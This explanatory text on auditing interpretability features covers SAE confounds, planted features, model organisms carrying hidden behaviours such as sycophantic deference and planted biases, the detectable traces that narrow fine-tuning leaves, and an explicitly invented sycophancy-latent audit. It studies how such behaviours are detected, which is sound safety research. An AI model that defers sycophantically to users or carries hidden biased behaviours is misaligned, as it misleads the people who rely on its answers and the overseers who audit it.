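An automatic name that matches the steering effect adds less support than it seems to, because both can depend on the same word. A language model could name the "sorry" latent "refusal" after reading refusals that contain apologies, and steering could increase refusals by adding apologies. A better test is whether the latent is active on refusals without an apology and whether steering makes those refusals more common.

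## How is one candidate feature audited from start to finish?

An audit should test the pipeline on cases with known answers before testing the candidate. The search for reasoning features described earlier had no positive control, so nobody knows whether a genuine feature would have passed. A negative control, where the right answer is known to be no, matters just as much, because without one the pipeline could be accepting everything.

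Suppose a researcher plants 20 features that track a behaviour and 20 that track only a cue, and the pipeline keeps 18 of the behavioural features and two of the cue features. A behavioural feature is nine times as likely to pass as a cue feature. But if only one candidate in ten is behavioural, a candidate that passes has just an even chance of being genuine, because behavioural features that pass make up 9% of all candidates (10% × 0.9) and cue features that pass make up another 9% (90% × 0.1).

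### Planted features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built artificial activations for this kind of test. Each activation is a sum of a few features drawn from 16,384 known directions. Some features tend to occur together, and some can occur only when a more general one does, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on these activations and graded each latent as a detector of the feature it matched best. The best SAE design had an F1 score of about 0.88. Probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974, so the activations contained information that the SAEs missed.

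When features occurred together more often, the SAEs reconstructed the activations better but detected individual features slightly less well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute this to SAEs mixing correlated features into a single latent. A confound can therefore enter through the SAE's training data, before anyone chooses a contrastive prompt set.

A planted feature should also be about as rare as the behaviour. In the synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues, one SAE design recovered 99.9% of features when all were equally common, but 43% when their frequencies varied. A control that used only common features would have made that design look nearly perfect. Artificial activations also have a more basic limit, because nobody knows how many features a real model has or whether they are all fixed directions.

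Chanin used artificial activations to check the benchmarks. One common benchmark score is meant to measure how well an SAE helps remove a spurious correlation. To compute it, a researcher trains a probe on biased data, such as a set in which every doctor is male, then sets the latents most associated with gender to zero and measures how much of the probe's bias disappears. Chanin computed the score for SAEs of known quality and found that better SAEs tended to score worse when the procedure removed many latents. On a real model, the score fell as SAE training went on, and in two of four SAEs this happened even at the standard setting of ten latents. A researcher relying on the score could conclude that an untrained SAE separates a concept from its confound better than a trained one.

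### Raising the correlation between two concepts

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (December 2025) tested whether learned features follow a concept or something correlated with it. They generated sentences from a grammar, so they knew the voice, tense, sentiment and subject area of each one. They then introduced a correlation between two properties, such as positive sentiment and science, and raised it step by step. At each step they trained new SAEs and probes on activations from two small models. They scored each method by how strongly its best single feature for each concept correlated with that concept.

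Probes did much better than SAEs. The scores of probes and most other methods stayed fairly steady up to a correlation of 0.5 and then fell. One SAE design, SSAE, held steady until the correlation reached 1, where no method can separate the concepts without further assumptions.

If a behaviour and a cue each occur in half of the texts, a correlation of 0.5 means that the cue appears in 75% of texts with the behaviour and 25% of those without it. The rates of 90% and 10% in the first section's toy model give a correlation of 0.8, which is in the range where most methods had deteriorated.

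Mueller and colleagues also steered with the latent that had the largest estimated effect on each concept value, such as "past tense" or "news". They divided its effect on that value by the sum of its effects on the seven to nine others. With standard SAEs this ratio averaged 0.30 in Pythia-70M and 0.25 in Gemma-2-2B, so the side effects together were roughly three to four times as large as the intended effect, though each one was usually smaller than it. The averages were the same whether the correlation in the SAE's training data was 0.1 or 0.9, which suggests that balancing that data would not have prevented the side effects. The experiment covers only four concepts in artificial sentences.

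### Which of two properties does a probe learn?

When a cue and a behaviour are perfectly aliased, the sizes of their effects on the activations often determine which one a probe will follow. Suppose the cue shifts the activation by a vector u and the behaviour shifts it by v. Texts with both differ from texts with neither by u + v, which is the difference-in-means direction. Measured from the midpoint between the two groups, a text with only the cue lies at (u − v)/2. Its score is

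(u + v) · (u − v)/2 = (|u|² − |v|²)/2

A positive score places a text in the behaviour group, so the direction classifies texts by whichever property moves the activation further. If the cue moves the activation by u = (3, 0) and the behaviour moves it by v = (0, 1), a text with only the cue scores 4 and a text with only the behaviour scores −4.

Experiments in 2026 measured this competition for 37 properties of text in Qwen3-1.7B, combined into 663 pairs. For each pair, experimenters trained a probe on texts where the two properties always occurred together, then tested it on texts where one occurred without the other. A single strength value for each property predicted which one the probe followed in 96.5% of the pairs not used to estimate the strengths. A property's strength closely matched how far it shifted the average activation. Language was among the strongest properties, and lying,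 harmfulness and sycophancy were among the weakest. Language models wrote and checked most of the texts, which may affect the exact ranking. Still, a probe for sycophancy seems likely to learn almost any other cue that coincides with sycophancy in its training data.

*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) recommends rescaling the activations before fitting the probe, so that every direction has the same variance and no two entries are correlated. This doesn't require knowing the cue, and it reduces the advantage of properties that dominate the variance. It is unreliable when the cue and the behaviour always occur together, because the data then contain only their combined shift, u + v.

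### Why planted behaviours can be too easy to find

Researchers also build "model organisms", which are whole models with a planted behaviour. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 of them, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as sycophantic deference to the user. The right answer is known for these models, but the training that plants a behaviour can leave signs that a natural behaviour would not.

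Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, demonstrated this in October 2025. They studied 33 models that had received further training (fine-tuning) on narrow material, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice:

1. They ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 unrelated web texts.
2. They averaged the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five tokens.
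3. They converted these differences into lists of related words, and steered the fine-tuned model with them.
4. They gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what the fine-tuning had been for.

For comparison, other agents could only chat with the models.

| What the agent had | Questions allowed | Found the broad aim | Found most details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
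| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from overfitting. If every training text is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by representing baking all the time. To test this, they took the component of the fine-tuned model's activation along the difference between the two models and replaced it with the original model's value. This worsened predictions of the fine-tuning texts in all three models tested and improved predictions of ordinary text in two. Broad training on varied chats left little or no trace. The traces also appear in the output, where *Diff Mining* (2026) reports recovering the subject of fine-tuning from differences in the models' next-token scores.

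A trace acts like a cue present in every text the fine-tuned model processes. If a latent is 0.9 higher in the fine-tuned model on prompts that elicit the behaviour and 0.7 higher on unrelated prompts, only 0.2 of the rise is specific to the behaviour. A pipeline that ranks this latent first has probably found the subject of the training data, and it might fail on a behaviour that arose naturally.

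### Does mixing in other data solve the problem?

Minder and colleagues recommend mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. Even one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning texts substantially weakened the traces. With equal amounts, no agent's average grade was higher than the grade for identifying the broad subject. But the models, especially Llama 3.2 1B, also learned the planted facts less well, and a weaker behaviour is harder to find anyway.

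In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods, and kept the strength of the behaviour roughly equal across them. They tested tools including an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Adding an equal amount of unrelated training data substantially lowered the oracle's accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Training a second model on the replies of a model with the quirk had a much larger effect. The oracle's accuracy averaged 16.3% on these models, against 41.1% on models trained directly. They recommend testing every method on models built in several ways, with the strength of the behaviour matched.

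Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, advise against routinely mixing in chat data because it can add a new cue. After they mixed it in, 11.1% of the models' reasoning traces contained bullet lists, compared with 1.5% for the original model. They prefer to average the fine-tuned weights with the original ones. In a model with a planted age bias, the bias appeared about as often after they gave the original weights a 20% share.

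Their results also suggest that unrealistic training does not always make discovery easier. An interpretability tool revealed less about a planted gender bias in models that had kept more of their chat quality, but more about a planted race bias in models that had kept more of their medical accuracy. The training method also mattered in *AuditBench*, where interpretability tools raised an auditing agent's success from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models trained on documents describing the planted behaviour, but made little difference on comparable models trained on examples of it. A pipeline's success on one planted behaviour is therefore weak evidence that it will find another.

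### An audit of an invented sycophancy latent

The latent and all the numbers in this example are invented. Sycophancy here means endorsing a user's false claim that the model can identify as false. A researcher has 200 replies that endorse a false claim and 200 that correct one, plus a held-out set of the same size. People have checked the reply labels, and the pipeline has passed tests with planted features. The researcher searches an SAE's 16,384 latents and picks the one that best separates the two groups. This latent is counted as either active or inactive on each reply, and its automatic description is "sycophancy".

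The latent's AUROC on the discovery set is 0.93. With this many replies, the best of 16,384 unrelated latents would typically reach about 0.62, so luck alone can't explain the result. But the researcher selected the latent for its high score, so 0.93 is probably an overestimate, and the latent may depend on something peculiar to these replies.

The AUROC on the held-out replies is 0.90, which rules out a pattern confined to the discovery set. But both sets come from the same source, so any cue they share could still explain the result.

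A text-only baseline that checks only for agreement phrases, such as "you're right" or "good point", then scores an AUROC of 0.91. These phrases appear in 91% of the endorsements and 9% of the corrections. For a yes-or-no detector, the AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the two rates, which gives 0.5 + 0.82/2 = 0.91. Separating the groups this well therefore doesn't require a signal of the model's inner state. The latent may still not be a phrase detector, because a latent for sycophancy could also score 0.90 on these replies.

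Whether a probe beats a text-only baseline can vary by model. In *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026), text-only baselines beat probes for sycophancy by 8.7% in Falcon-H1R, but the probe won by 15.2% in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

The researcher balances the phrases across the groups to separate the two explanations. The new set has 100 replies in each of four cells, including replies that endorse the claim without an agreement phrase ("Yes, the capital of Australia is Sydney") and replies that correct it after an agreement phrase ("You're right that it's confusing, but the capital is Canberra"). The table shows how often the latent is active in each cell.

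| Reply | With an agreement phrase | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses the false claim | 98% | 20% |
| Corrects the false claim | 82% | 4% |

On the balanced set, the latent is active on 59% of endorsements and 43% of corrections, so its AUROC for sycophancy falls to 0.58. Its AUROC for agreement phrases on the same replies is 0.89. In the formula f = αB + βC, α is 0.16 and β is 0.78. These values also reproduce the held-out result, because 0.16 + 0.78 × 0.82 = 0.80, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.90. These results rule out sycophancy as the main explanation.

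The remaining difference of 16 percentage points is about five standard errors above zero, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The feature could be responding weakly to sycophancy. But every endorsement agrees with the user and every correction disagrees, so the feature could also be responding to agreement in general, or to agreement phrases missing from the researcher's list. Testing it on replies in which the model rightly agrees with a true claim would help distinguish these explanations.

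Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in real models in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. They used simple facts and sums that the model answered correctly when asked neutrally, and varied whether the user's claim was true. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, so later layers do distinguish the two, but a candidate from an early layer may represent agreement of any kind.

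It is less certain what the later layers distinguish. They could be separating false answers from true ones, because sycophantic agreement always gives a false answer and genuine agreement always gives a true one. Replies that wrongly reject a true claim would help to test this, but none of the paper's three directions corresponds to that behaviour.

Steering would not show that the invented latent's name is correct. Making "you're right" more likely could by itself lead the model to agree more often, just as promoting "sorry" can lead to refusals.

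The evidence supports the narrower claim that the latent detects agreement phrases in replies like these. It might still help pick out replies to review, as long as sycophantic replies keep using those phrases. On the balanced set, though, it misses 80% of endorsements without an agreement phrase and flags 82% of corrections that contain one.

### Controls from cheap to expensive

A text-only baseline uses no latents, so the researcher could have run it before the search and balanced the phrases from the start. Tests with planted features take the most resources, but the researcher can reuse one set across many audits. The resource estimates below are rough and assume that the researcher has stored the activations.

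| Confound or error | Control | Cost | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording or length predicts the label | Text-only baseline | Minutes | That the latent tracks the behaviour as well |
| Luck among thousands of latents | Held-out texts and shuffled labels | Minutes to hours | A cue shared by all the texts |
| Topic reverses the sign | Differences within each topic | Minutes to hours | Topics that nobody recorded |
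| Traces of fine-tuning | Unrelated texts | One extra run of both models | Traces that appear only on related texts |
| Trigger words | Token insertion | Several extra runs | That the latent also responds to the behaviour |
| One choice of wrapper | Several wordings | One run per wording | A cue in every wording |
| Format, source or stock phrases | Balanced four-cell set | Days of writing and checking | Cues that nobody thought to balance |
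| Label errors that follow a cue | Random sample of human labels | Days of labelling | Mistakes the labellers share |
| An effect that any latent would have | Steering with random latents | Many generated and graded replies | That the latent is inactive when the behaviour occurs naturally |
| A pipeline that accepts or rejects everything | Planted features and behaviours | Training several SAEs or models | That natural behaviours differ from planted ones |
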